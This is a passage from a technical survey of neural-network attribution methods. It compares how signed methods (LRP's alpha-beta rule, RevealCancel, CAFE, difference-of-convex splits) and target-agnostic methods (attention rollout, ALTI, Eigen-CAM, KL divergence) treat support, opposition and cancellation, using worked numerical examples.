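The paper that introduced LRP already included a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. It is called the *alpha-beta rule*. As before, let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and write $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the sizes of its positive and negative parts, at least one of which is zero. The rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j \qquad \text{with } \alpha - \beta = 1$$

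The positive contributions to neuron $j$ share $\alpha R_j$, and the negative ones share $-\beta R_j$. The constraint $\alpha - \beta = 1$ makes these amounts sum to $R_j$, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any relevance that goes to biases.

Separate denominators prevent the very large scores that arise when a neuron's value is close to zero. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the contributions of 3 and −2.99 from the earlier example receive scores of 2 and −1 instead of 300 and −299.

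However, the size of the opposition depends on the user's choice of $\beta$. If the second contribution were −0.01 instead of −2.99, it would still receive −1. The rule therefore shows which sources opposed a neuron and their strengths relative to one another, but not relative to the sources that supported it. If a neuron has no negative contributions, nothing offsets the $\alpha$ share, and its relevance doubles.

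"Positive" in this rule means raising the next neuron's value before its nonlinearity. The final sign is relative to the output, as in basic LRP. But the sum over $j$ combines the relevance that neuron $i$ receives from different neurons, so a source that supports the output through one neuron and opposes it through another can still end up with zero relevance. The rule also doesn't help with the XNOR network, because inactive neurons contribute nothing to the output and so receive no relevance to pass on.

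Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the negative share. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) identifies this version with deep Taylor decomposition, another early method. If the starting relevance is positive, nothing can cancel, but this version also loses some support. A source raises the output when it inhibits a neuron that inhibits the output, but with $\beta = 0$ it gets no credit for this. Some rules of this kind also return nearly the same map whichever class the user picks.

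*RevealCancel*, a variant of DeepLIFT from 2017, measures what the positive and negative inputs to a neuron would do in either order. Suppose a neuron applies the function $f$, its input at the baseline is $z_0$, and the inputs raise this by $\Delta^+$ and lower it by $\Delta^-$. The positive inputs share the amount

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z_0 + \Delta^+) - f(z_0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z_0 + \Delta^+ - \Delta^-) - f(z_0 - \Delta^-)\big]$$

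and the negative inputs share the rest of the change in the neuron's output. This is the Shapley value for two players, where one player is the group of positive inputs and the other is the group of negative inputs. "Positive" here means raising the neuron's input relative to the baseline.

RevealCancel prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling inside a neuron, but they can still cancel when summed across paths. At the first hidden neuron of the XNOR network, $x_1$ raises the input by 1 and $x_2$ lowers it by 1, so RevealCancel gives $x_1$ a score of ½ and $x_2$ a score of −½. At the second hidden neuron, the scores are reversed. Both neurons have a weight of −1 to the output, so $x_1$ gets −½ through the first neuron and +½ through the second, which sum to zero.

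### Two scores all the way through

CAFE avoids both kinds of cancellation by carrying two non-negative scores for each input through the whole network. The positive score starts as the amount by which the input exceeds its baseline, and the negative score as the amount by which it falls short. A positive weight keeps the scores in place and a negative weight swaps them, because reducing a value that lowers the target raises the target. Biases have their own pair of scores.

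The nonlinearity is the difficult step. For each neuron, CAFE compares the output at the baseline with the actual output and with the outputs that the positive and negative inputs would produce separately. The user sets a constant $c$ between 0 and 1 to control how much of the cancelled effects the scores include. With $c = 0$, the scores reflect only changes that took place, while with $c = 1$ they also include the full change that the positive and negative inputs would each have caused alone.

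In the XNOR network with $c = 1$, $x_1$ keeps a positive score of 1 at the first hidden neuron because it would have raised that neuron to 1 if $x_2$ had not cancelled it. At the second neuron, $x_1$ has a negative score of 1. The output weights of −1 reverse the signs of these scores, so $x_1$ ends with −1 from the first path and +1 from the second. CAFE reports the two numbers without adding them.

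A second example from Dejl and colleagues shows how much the choice of method matters. It uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The network is $y = \mathrm{GELU}(50x_1 - 51x_2)$, with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 2). From baseline to input, the value inside the GELU falls from −1 to −2, and the output rises from −0.16 to −0.05.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
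|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −8.52 | +8.69 |
| Basic LRP | +2.28 | −2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| RevealCancel | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| CAFE, $c = 0$ | +0 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −0 |
| CAFE, $c = 1$ | +49.16 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −49.16 |

The integrated gradients scores sum to 0.11, so they satisfy completeness. But Dejl and colleagues object that a score of 5.77 for $x_2$ overstates its effect, because lowering the GELU's input can raise the output by at most 0.16. The scores with $c = 1$ are even larger, but they have a concrete meaning for $x_1$. If $x_1$ alone had changed, the output would have risen by about 49, whereas changing $x_1$ with $x_2$ already at 2 lowers the output by 0.05.

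"Positive" in CAFE therefore means raising the target, but when $c > 0$ it includes increases that never happened. The output barely moved, so a reader who takes +49.16 as a description of the actual computation would be badly misled.

To test the method, Dejl and colleagues generated data in which some features switch off the effects of others, and worked out the scores that a correct explanation should give. In one setting with two features that could be switched off, CAFE's typical error fell steadily as $c$ rose, from 3.27 at $c = 0$ to 0.35 at $c = 1$. The typical error was 1.59 for the best competing method (a sampling estimate of Shapley values) and 3.18 for integrated gradients. The fall in CAFE's error as $c$ rose suggests that the correct scores were defined to credit cancelled effects, which CAFE with a high $c$ is designed to report.

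The tests on real data are more informative. The 2025 revision of *Hidden Conflicts* uses seven tabular datasets to measure *infidelity*, the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes after a substantial change to the input. With $c = 0.5$, CAFE matched or beat every method of similar speed on the multilayer perceptrons, and on five of the seven datasets for FT-Transformers. On a dataset of home-equity loans, infidelity was 11.89 for CAFE and 13.81 for integrated gradients, but some differences were small, such as 27.549 for CAFE and 27.554 for gradient times input on census data about income.

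These comparisons used a combined score, the positive score minus the negative one, because the other methods produce only one number. On the XNOR network, the combined score is zero for both inputs, as is every other method's score. The benchmarks therefore support CAFE's treatment of conflicts inside neurons, but they don't test whether two separate scores are useful. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that this would require user studies.

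One experiment by Dejl and colleagues depends on keeping positive and negative scores separate. They define a *conflict score* as the smaller of two totals, the sum of all positive scores and the sum of all negative scores. They trained an image classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, where both digits indicated the label. They then replaced the lower digit with either a picture of clothing or a random digit, which could indicate a different label from the upper one. Both replacements reduced the network's highest logit by a similar amount, so that logit alone couldn't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a contradictory one. The conflict score tended to rise only with the random digit. They describe this part of their work as exploratory.

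### When "negative" means "irrelevant"

In some methods, a negative score marks parts of the image that have little to do with the target, even if they don't oppose it. Nam and Lee reach this view by criticising the alpha-beta rule. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, they compute the positive and negative shares for "dog" separately. The two maps look much alike, and the negative one doesn't single out the cat, because both shares depend on how active each neuron is and the neurons that respond to the dog are highly active. Subtracting one map from the other therefore removes part of the dog's own relevance.

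Relative Attributing Propagation, an earlier method from the same group, treats a highly active neuron as important whether it acts through positive or negative weights. It gives such neurons the largest share of relevance, which separates the object from the irrelevant background. The background gets negative scores, but these don't show that it lowered the logit.

Nam and Lee's gradient hedging first makes a map by multiplying activations by gradients averaged over each channel (one feature map in a convolutional layer). It then scales the positive and negative parts to have equal totals, and counts as evidence only the places where the positive part exceeds the negative one. The user can adjust how much counts as evidence. The method passes this evidence back towards the input as positive relevance. It treats other objects and the background as contrary evidence and gives them weak negative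 scores.

Nam and Lee report that their method outperforms others on several tests, including the *pointing game*, which checks whether the highest score falls on the labelled object. These tests are useful for someone who wants to locate the object, but they don't show whether a negative score identifies something that lowered the logit. The method's maps therefore aren't good evidence about opposition.

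### Even and odd numbers of negative weights

If the input to a ReLU network is positive, a path with an even number of negative weights supports the output by raising it, and a path with an odd number opposes it by lowering it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) turns this into a two-player game, based on an earlier proof that a ReLU network's output equals the value of such a game.

The game starts at the output and moves backward from neuron to neuron. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue. If the player continues, a random draw picks the next neuron, and neurons connected by larger weights are more likely to be picked. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, so whose turn it is shows whether the number of negative weights so far is even or odd. Under optimal play, the game continues through active neurons and stops at inactive ones.

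Each input has two non-negative totals, one for the paths that arrive on each player's turn. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that the first total minus the second is the gradient. An example is the small network from the discussion of LRP, $t = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$, at the input (1, 2). The path from $x_1$ through the first neuron has strength 2 and one negative weight, and the path through the second has strength 12 and no negative weights. The totals for $x_1$ are therefore 12 for and 2 against, while the gradient is only their difference, 10. For $x_2$, both paths contain one negative weight, so the totals are 0 for and 6 against.

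A second version of the game recovers the alpha-beta rule, including its attribution maps. These maps also subtract one total from the other, so readers can see support and opposition separately only if someone reports both totals.

Some evidence suggests that the paths contain information that the maps lose. *Playing the Network Backward* compares a trained network with copies in which random numbers progressively replace the trained weights. A measure of distance between their sets of paths distinguished the trained network from the randomised copies even where their maps looked similar. In image-classification tests on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a modified alpha-beta rule derived from the game also placed more of the attribution on the right object than any competing method tested. This result shows where the scores fall, but doesn't show that the separate totals are correct.

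The game wouldn't reveal the conflict in the XNOR network, because play stops at the inactive hidden neurons before it reaches the inputs. A related split reveals it by writing the network as $f = g - h$, where neither $g$ nor $h$ decreases when an input increases. Any ReLU network can be split this way. Zimmermann and Loho (2026) use a split of this kind, into a difference of convex functions, directly for attribution.

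One way to build the split is to replace each neuron's value with a pair of numbers whose difference is that value. The first number collects everything that pushes the neuron up and the second everything that pushes it down, so each calculation needs only non-negative weights. If these sums are $u$ and $v$, the ReLU can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u - v) = \max(u, v) - v$$

and neither $\max(u, v)$ nor $v$ falls when $u$ or $v$ rises. Applying this to both hidden neurons of the XNOR network gives

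$$y = \underbrace{(1 + x_1 + x_2)}_{g} - \underbrace{2\max(x_1, x_2)}_{h}$$

Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises both $g$ and $h$ by 2. By symmetry, each input accounts for half of each increase, so both inputs have scores of +1 and −1, as in CAFE.

But the split is not unique. Adding $10x_1$ to both $g$ and $h$ leaves the output unchanged and gives $x_1$ scores of +11 and −11. A network can contain the same redundancy, for example if one neuron adds $10x_1$ to the output and another subtracts it. CAFE's two scores for $x_1$ would then both grow by 10 in magnitude, while integrated gradients would give the same scores as before. Separate scores for support and opposition therefore depend on how a network computes its output, so two networks that compute the same function can have different scores. This is a drawback for someone who cares only about the function, but it may be what someone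 studying the network's internal mechanism wants.

### Missing concepts

Two separate scores don't help if the relevant thing is absent from the input. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study what they call *encoded absences*. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron requires a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a separate source of positive input that keeps it active when the concept is missing.

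Their example is a network that recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of features typical of other breeds. Suppose the logit for "Irish setter" is $3a - 4b$, where $a = 1$ if the photograph shows a setter's features and $b = 1$ if it shows a spaniel's snout. For a photograph of a setter, the logit is 3, all of it from $a$. Because the snout is absent, $b$ gets a score of zero in both streams, even though the logit would be −1 if the snout were present. With a baseline that contains the snout, $b$ would get $-4 \times (0 - 1) = +4$, but the usual baseline, a black image, doesn't contain one.

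Hesse and colleagues propose computing the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes. On a photograph of a spaniel, the snout gets a score of −4, which shows that its presence counts against "Irish setter". They call this "non-target attribution", although it does have a target in the sense used here, the logit for "Irish setter". They also suggest searching for the input that minimizes a neuron's value before its nonlinearity, instead of the usual search for the input that maximizes it.

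They tested both ideas on a small convolutional network that they built by hand and modelled on motion-detecting neurons in flies. Its first output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, and its second output averages the two. A sequence with motion in both directions therefore excites and inhibits the first output at once. The two modified methods showed that leftward motion inhibits this output, but standard attribution and a display of the patches that activated it most did not.

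Hesse and colleagues built the network, so they knew the right answer, which made the test clean but also easy. They report that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also use absences, and that accounting for absences helped remove biases from models. They warn that a negative score on an image from another class can be noise and doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence. Adding the concept to an image and checking whether the activation falls would test directly whether it does.

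### The case for discarding negative scores

Some researchers discard the negative scores because these may be unreliable, as they were in Ancona and colleagues' tests on a large image classifier. Discarding them can also work better in practice.

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) used attributions to predict where people look. In a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence about it. When they heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before hearing the word "cake", because it was the only edible object. When they heard "the boy will move", their gaze was less focused, since he could move any of the objects.

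To reproduce this, Shankar and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They used an extension of integrated gradients to score every pair of a word and an image patch, with negative scores for mismatches. They then set the negative scores to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1. They also tried normalisations that keep the negative information, but setting negative scores to zero worked best.

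The team tested four CLIP models on the 18 images from the original experiment, each paired with two sentences. They measured the attribution on the target object, such as the cake, minus the average on the other objects. Before the noun, this difference was 0.23 to 0.32 higher for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move", which was statistically significant in all four models. At the noun, the gap between the verbs was not significant in any model, as expected. But the drop in this gap from before the noun to the noun was significant in only one model, so the evidence for that part of the human pattern is weaker.

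Discarding negative scores makes sense when predicting gaze. A person can't look at an object for a negative amount of time, so the prediction has to replace those scores with something else. The evidence comes from only 18 images in one experiment, so it is hard to know whether zero would also be the best replacement for other scenes and sentences.

The result doesn't show that the negative scores were wrong about CLIP. Testing that would require removing the patches with negative scores and checking whether the match between image and text improves. If the scores for "eat" were 4 for the cake, 0 for a toy train and −3 for a ball, setting negatives to zero would give the train and the ball the same score. That may be harmless for predicting gaze, but someone asking why CLIP gave the image and text a low match would need the ball's negative score.

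## What do target-agnostic attributions measure, and what do they discard?

Even without their negative scores, the attributions in the gaze study still explained a single output. Target-agnostic attributions instead use activity inside the network, combine a source's effects on all the outputs, or measure how far the output probabilities move when the source is removed. Most of these scores have no sign, but they have little else in common, and a source can score high on one kind and zero on another.

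### Attention rollout

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, its *representation*, and updates it in every layer. Part of the update comes from *attention*, which mixes in information from other tokens. The attention weights set the proportions of the mixture. They are never negative, and for each token they sum to 1.

A large weight in a late layer doesn't show that an input token mattered, because by then every representation contains information from many tokens. To trace the weights back to the input, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout*:

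$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I \qquad\qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over the attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries each token's old representation forward and adds the update to it.

Suppose there are two tokens and two layers. In both layers, token 1 gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to token 2, while token 2 gives 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to itself. Then

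$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.61 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first row, 48% of token 1's final representation is attributed to token 1 and 52% to token 2. The 48% is the sum of $0.6 \times 0.6$, for the path that stays at token 1, and $0.4 \times 0.3$, for the path that goes through token 2 and back.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They also replaced each token with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation with this measure was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

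Because rollout multiplies and adds non-negative numbers, it can't show that a word counted against a prediction. In one example, the plural noun "systems" stood between the subject, "article", and a missing verb. The model correctly predicted a singular verb, and rollout gave relatively high scores to both nouns. Grammatically, "article" is the reason for the singular verb and "systems" is a distraction, but the scores don't distinguish these roles.

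The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also an assumption. It implies that after six layers only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of a token's representation has come straight through the residual connections. If the residual connection carried 90% in each layer, that share would be 53%. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of their simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how attention would pass information along, not how the hidden representations actually change.

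Rollout also stops before the classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it on an image classifier because it closely follows the route that information takes through the network, but notes that it scores image patches regardless of which class has the highest logit. *AtMan* (2023) tried to give rollout a target by appending the answer to the prompt and measuring the attention from the answer's tokens. Rollout still did not use the output distribution. On a test of finding the relevant part of a text, its mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which measures the effect of suppressing attention to a token. Some of the gap may be due to the model AtMan used, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that this biases rollout towards the start of the input.

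### ALTI

An attention weight doesn't show how much a token contributes, because the weight multiplies a vector that may be long or short. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore work with the contributed vectors themselves. Let $y_i$ be the output of an attention block for token $i$, including the residual connection, and let $T_{ij}$ be the vector that token $j$ contributes to it. Apart from bias terms, the vectors $T_{ij}$ add up to $y_i$. Their method, ALTI, gives token $j$ a large share if its vector is close to the total:

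$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik} \rVert_1\big)}$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three tokens contribute $(3, -1)$, $(2, -3)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which add up to $(4, -3)$. This total has norm 7, and the three vectors lie at distances of 3, 2 and 9 from it in the same norm. Subtracting the distances from 7 gives 4, 5 and −2. ALTI replaces the −2 with zero and divides each value by their sum, so the shares are 4/9, 5/9 and 0.

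These numbers have a familiar form. The 4 for the first token is $3 + 1$, its contribution to each entry multiplied by the sign of that entry in the total. The −2 for the third token is $-1 - 1$. As long as no contribution exceeds the entry it helps to produce, ALTI's score before clipping is

$$\sum_k \mathrm{sign}(y_{ik})\, T_{ijk}$$

which is target-sign normalisation with the entries of the hidden vector as targets. The clipping then gives a token that opposed the total the same score as a token that did nothing. ALTI multiplies the resulting shares across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

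Accounting for direction seems to help. Ferrando and colleagues compared a version of ALTI with an earlier measure that uses only the length of each contributed vector, using the same multiplication across layers for both. They removed the highest-scoring words from film-review sentences and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. In BERT, a language model used here as a classifier, it fell by an average of 0.30 with ALTI's measure and 0.13 with the lengths.

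ALTI also beat rollout and the gradient-based methods in every model and dataset tested. On this measure, it exceeded the best gradient-based method, a form of integrated gradients, by 58% on average. This is surprising because the test tracks the probability of a class that ALTI never uses. A likely explanation is that training had already shaped the representation that ALTI explains. The classifier reads a single token's final representation, so most of what enters that representation probably bears on the class.

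However, the comparison doesn't show that ALTI beats signed attribution, because the competing gradient-based scores had lost their signs too. A gradient-based method gives one score for each number in a token's embedding, and Ferrando and colleagues combined these using the length of the vector or an average of absolute values, which removes the signs. They also point out that ALTI can't explain each class separately, because it leaves out the classifier.

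### ALTI-Logit restores a target

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, added the missing step for language models. Such a model computes the logit of a word $w$ by taking the dot product of the final representation with a vector $U_w$ that belongs to that word. The final representation is the sum of the updates from all the layers, so the logit is a sum too, and each update has its own signed contribution to it. Let $T^l_j$ be the vector that attention in layer $l$ adds to the final position from position $j$, and let $m^{l-1}_{js}$ be ALTI's share of input token $s$ in the representation at position $j$ entering that layer. The score of token $s$ is

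$$\sum_l \sum_j m^{l-1}_{js}\,\big(T^l_j \cdot U_w\big)$$

In their illustration, the next word is "time". The representations at two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The input token "upon" makes up half of the first representation and a quarter of the second, so its score is $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$. ALTI alone gives only these shares. If the same two representations lowered another word's logit by 10 and 4, the shares would be the same, but the score of "upon" for that word would be −6.

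The method can also explain a logit difference. In one sentence, the model had to choose between "has" and "have", and the scores for the difference showed that it relied on "report", the head of the subject. Ferrando and colleagues tested this more widely on sentences where a grammatical rule fixes which earlier word decides the answer. ALTI-Logit ranked that word higher than the gradient-based and erasure-based methods did. A simpler version, which treats each position as still representing its own input token, did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

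The restored signs are only partly reliable, because the shares $m$ can't be negative. Suppose a representation adds 10 to a logit, of which one input token accounts for +14 and another for −4. If ALTI gives each token a share of one half, both receive +5, including the token that lowered the logit. The scores also cover only what attention adds. The transformer's fully connected layers also change the logit, but the method doesn't divide their contributions among the input tokens, so the scores don't generally add up to the logit.

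### Eigen-CAM

*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes a map for convolutional networks using only the activations of the last convolutional layer, with no class score or gradient. Each position in the image has an activation in every channel. Eigen-CAM finds the *first principal component*, the combination of channels that accounts for the most activity across all positions, and scores each position by how strongly that combination is active there.

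Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the dog activates one channel at strength 10, and the cat activates another at strength 4. The first principal component is the dog's channel, so the map shows the dog and gives the cat a score of zero, whichever class the network predicts. *CAManim* (2023) reports a similar failure, in which Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog although the class of interest was the cat. The second component may show the cat, but the user must already know which component corresponds to which class. A negative value in the map does not indicate evidence against a class, because multiplying a principal component by −1 gives an equally valid one.

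Bany Muhammad and Yeasin regard independence from the class as a strength. They made tiny changes to images that caused a network to predict the wrong class. Grad-CAM, which weights the channels by the gradient of a class score, then produced a different map, while Eigen-CAM's map stayed almost identical and still covered the object. They inferred that the changes to the images affect mainly the classification layers. This stability is useful for locating objects, but it also means that Eigen-CAM's map can't explain why the prediction changed.

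Eigen-CAM's localisation results are good but vary by network. On VGG-16, its error rate was 47.7%, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-101, it was 55.3%, compared with 48.3% for an older method. The older methods' figures cover only images that the network classified correctly, so they are not fully comparable with Eigen-CAM's. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states the main limitation, which is that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contributions to the class prediction.

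### A norm over the outputs

Other target-agnostic methods compute a score from all the outputs together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score in a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. The method searches for components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. These components are the sources in the attribution.

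To score component $c$ on an input, the method first estimates its effect on each output $o$. It multiplies the gradient with respect to every weight $\theta_k$ by the component's part of that weight, $P_{c,k}$, and adds up the products. This is gradient times input with weights in place of inputs. The method then takes the *root mean square* over the $d$ outputs, which means squaring the effects, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

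$$a_{c,o} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial \theta_k}\, P_{c,k} \qquad\qquad A_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} a_{c,o}^2}$$

During training, the method runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them so that the outputs match the original network's. The scores therefore need to reflect whether removing a component would change the outputs, in either direction. The signed effects $a_{c,o}$ are unsuitable for this ranking because a component that strongly lowers an output would rank last.

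The squaring comes after the sum over weights, so it prevents cancellation between outputs but not between weights that affect the same output. If two weights in a component change the same output by +2 and −2, those changes sum to zero before the squaring. Braun and colleagues also warn that gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a component, for example where attention has saturated, and expect to need a method like integrated gradients.

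For a classifier, the norm also counts changes that don't affect the probabilities. Suppose the logits of classes A and B are the sums of contributions from two sources. Source $u$ adds 2 to A and −2 to B, and source $v$ adds 2 to both. Each source's contributions have a root mean square of $\sqrt{(4+4)/2} = 2$. The logits are 4 and 0, which give A a probability of 0.982. Removing $u$ makes both logits 2 and reduces the probability to 0.5. Removing $v$ makes the logits 2 and −2, so the probability stays at 0.982.

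| Source | Logit A | Logit B | Root mean square | A minus B | Probability of A without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | +2 | −2 | 2 | +4 | 0.5 |
| $v$ | +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 0.982 |

The networks in Braun and colleagues' own experiments output quantities rather than logits, so adding 2 to every output is a real change and this problem doesn't arise. For logits, subtracting each source's average contribution before taking the norm partly fixes the problem, leaving $u$ with 2 and $v$ with zero.

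In the toy network with cat and dog logits, the norm ranked the inputs in the wrong order. It was 2.2 for the first input and 10 for the second, but the first contributed more to the difference between the classes. Most of the second input's effect was common to both.

### How far the output distribution moves

A more direct approach compares the output probabilities with and without the source. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ on the full input and $q_c$ its probability after someone removes the source, the divergence is

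$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example, removing $u$ gives a divergence of 0.60, and removing $v$ gives 0. In the toy network, the divergence is 0.10 for the first input and 0.03 for the second, which is the opposite of the norm's ordering.

To see how this differs from a norm, let $\delta_c$ be the source's contribution to the logit of class $c$, and suppose that removing the source subtracts exactly that amount. Substituting the new softmax probabilities into the definition gives

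$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c\, \delta_c + \ln \sum_c p_c\, e^{-\delta_c}$$

If every $\delta_c$ is 2, the two terms are 2 and −2, so the KL divergence is zero. For small contributions, the divergence is approximately half the variance of the $\delta_c$, with each class weighted by its probability. The root mean square weights all classes equally and includes any contribution common to them, whereas the KL divergence removes the common part and hardly changes when the logit of a very unlikely class changes slightly.

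*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) uses this measure to find which dimensions of a language model's representations affect its behaviour. It sets one dimension to zero, computes the divergence between the original and altered predictions, and averages over 10,000 predictions. The paper uses divergence instead of accuracy or perplexity (how well the model predicts the actual text) because the aim was to measure how much the predictions change, whether or not they get worse. The score therefore needs no label. Jethani and colleagues call attributions of this kind *distribution-aware*, and their SHAP-KL is an example. Researchers also commonly use KL divergence to decide which parts of a language model belong to a circuit.

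The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For source $u$, it is 0.60 from the full distribution to the altered one, but 1.33 in the other direction. *IHDec* (2026), which measures how much one role's part of a prompt influences a language model, objects that this order is arbitrary and that the divergence is infinite if removal reduces a possible token's probability to zero. It instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the divergences of both distributions from their midpoint. This is 0.18 for $u$ in either order and never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Infinite values matter less for a plain softmax, which never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

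Neither divergence shows which class gained probability. Suppose classes A and B each have a probability of 0.5. Removing one source raises A's probability to 0.7, and removing another instead lowers it to 0.3. The first source had raised B's probability and the second had raised A's, but the KL divergence is 0.087 in both cases.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, make this loss explicit by computing a signed map and a KL map from the same predictions. To remove a patch from a photograph, they fill it with several alternatives from a generative network, which samples plausible content given the surroundings, and average the classifier's predictions. The signed score of a patch for class $c$ is then the change in log-probability, $\ln(p_c / q_c)$. The KL score is the average of these signed scores over all the classes, weighted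 by $p_c$. For source $u$, the signed scores are +0.675 for A and −3.325 for B, and

$$0.982 \times 0.675 + 0.018 \times (-3.325) = 0.60$$

In one photograph, the classifier mistook a parachute for a balloon. The KL map showed which regions were informative. The signed map for "balloon" showed that the orange fabric supported that class and the rope counted against it, presumably because balloons don't have one. For another image, where the two most likely classes were "scuba diver" and "coral reef", the signed maps showed that the diver and the reef had opposite effects on the two classes. In a photograph of a snow leopard, the animal's face supported both of the most likely classes. A KL map can't distinguish these patterns. Yi and colleagues still recommend it when several classes are probable, because explaining any single class then doesn't adequately describe the classifier's behaviour.

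Both maps depend on how one removes a source. Yi and colleagues show a photograph of a bird for which the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.44. Filling part of the background with random values lowered the probability to 0.16, and doing the same to the bird lowered it to 0.19. The altered images looked unlike anything in the training data, so the probability fell wherever the noise was. The background would therefore appear informative under a KL score.

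A method can also use divergences and signed scores in sequence, as does the one Sarti and colleagues built to study how translation models use context. It first compares the model's output distributions with and without the preceding sentences to find which words of the translation the context affected. Explaining the choice of any of these words still requires a target, so the method then chooses a contrastive one for each. If the model writes "elles", the French feminine for "they", but would have written "ils" without the context, the target can be the difference between the two. An attribution method then finds the words in the context that account for that difference.

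### Averaging over inputs

So far, each score has described one input. To describe a network in general, researchers average scores over many inputs, which discards information in a similar way to taking a norm over outputs. Suppose three sources, P, Q and M, make the following contributions to a target on four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Raw mean | Sign-normalised mean | Root mean square |
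|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | | | |

The raw means are all zero, so by this measure the network doesn't seem to use any of the three sources. The sign-normalised means show that P consistently facilitates the target and Q consistently inhibits it. But M facilitates the target on inputs 1 and 4 and inhibits it on inputs 2 and 3, so its sign-normalised mean is zero. The root mean square shows that M has an effect, but it can't distinguish M from Q, which inhibits the target on every input. It would also be 1 for a source whose contributions were random errors of +1 and −1 in the attribution method, which the other two means would tend to average out.

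Completeness holds for two of the columns. The raw means add up to zero, which is the target's mean, and the sign-normalised means add up to 2, which is the mean of the target's absolute value. The root mean squares can rank the sources, but they aren't shares of a total, because they add up to 5 while the target's root mean square is about 2.2.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, accepted this cost. They wanted a graph of a whole network, with features as nodes and connections whose strength shows how much a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. They computed the effect of feature $j$ on feature $i$ for every input $x$ with integrated gradients, written $A_{ij}(x)$, and combined the results over $N$ inputs:

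$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

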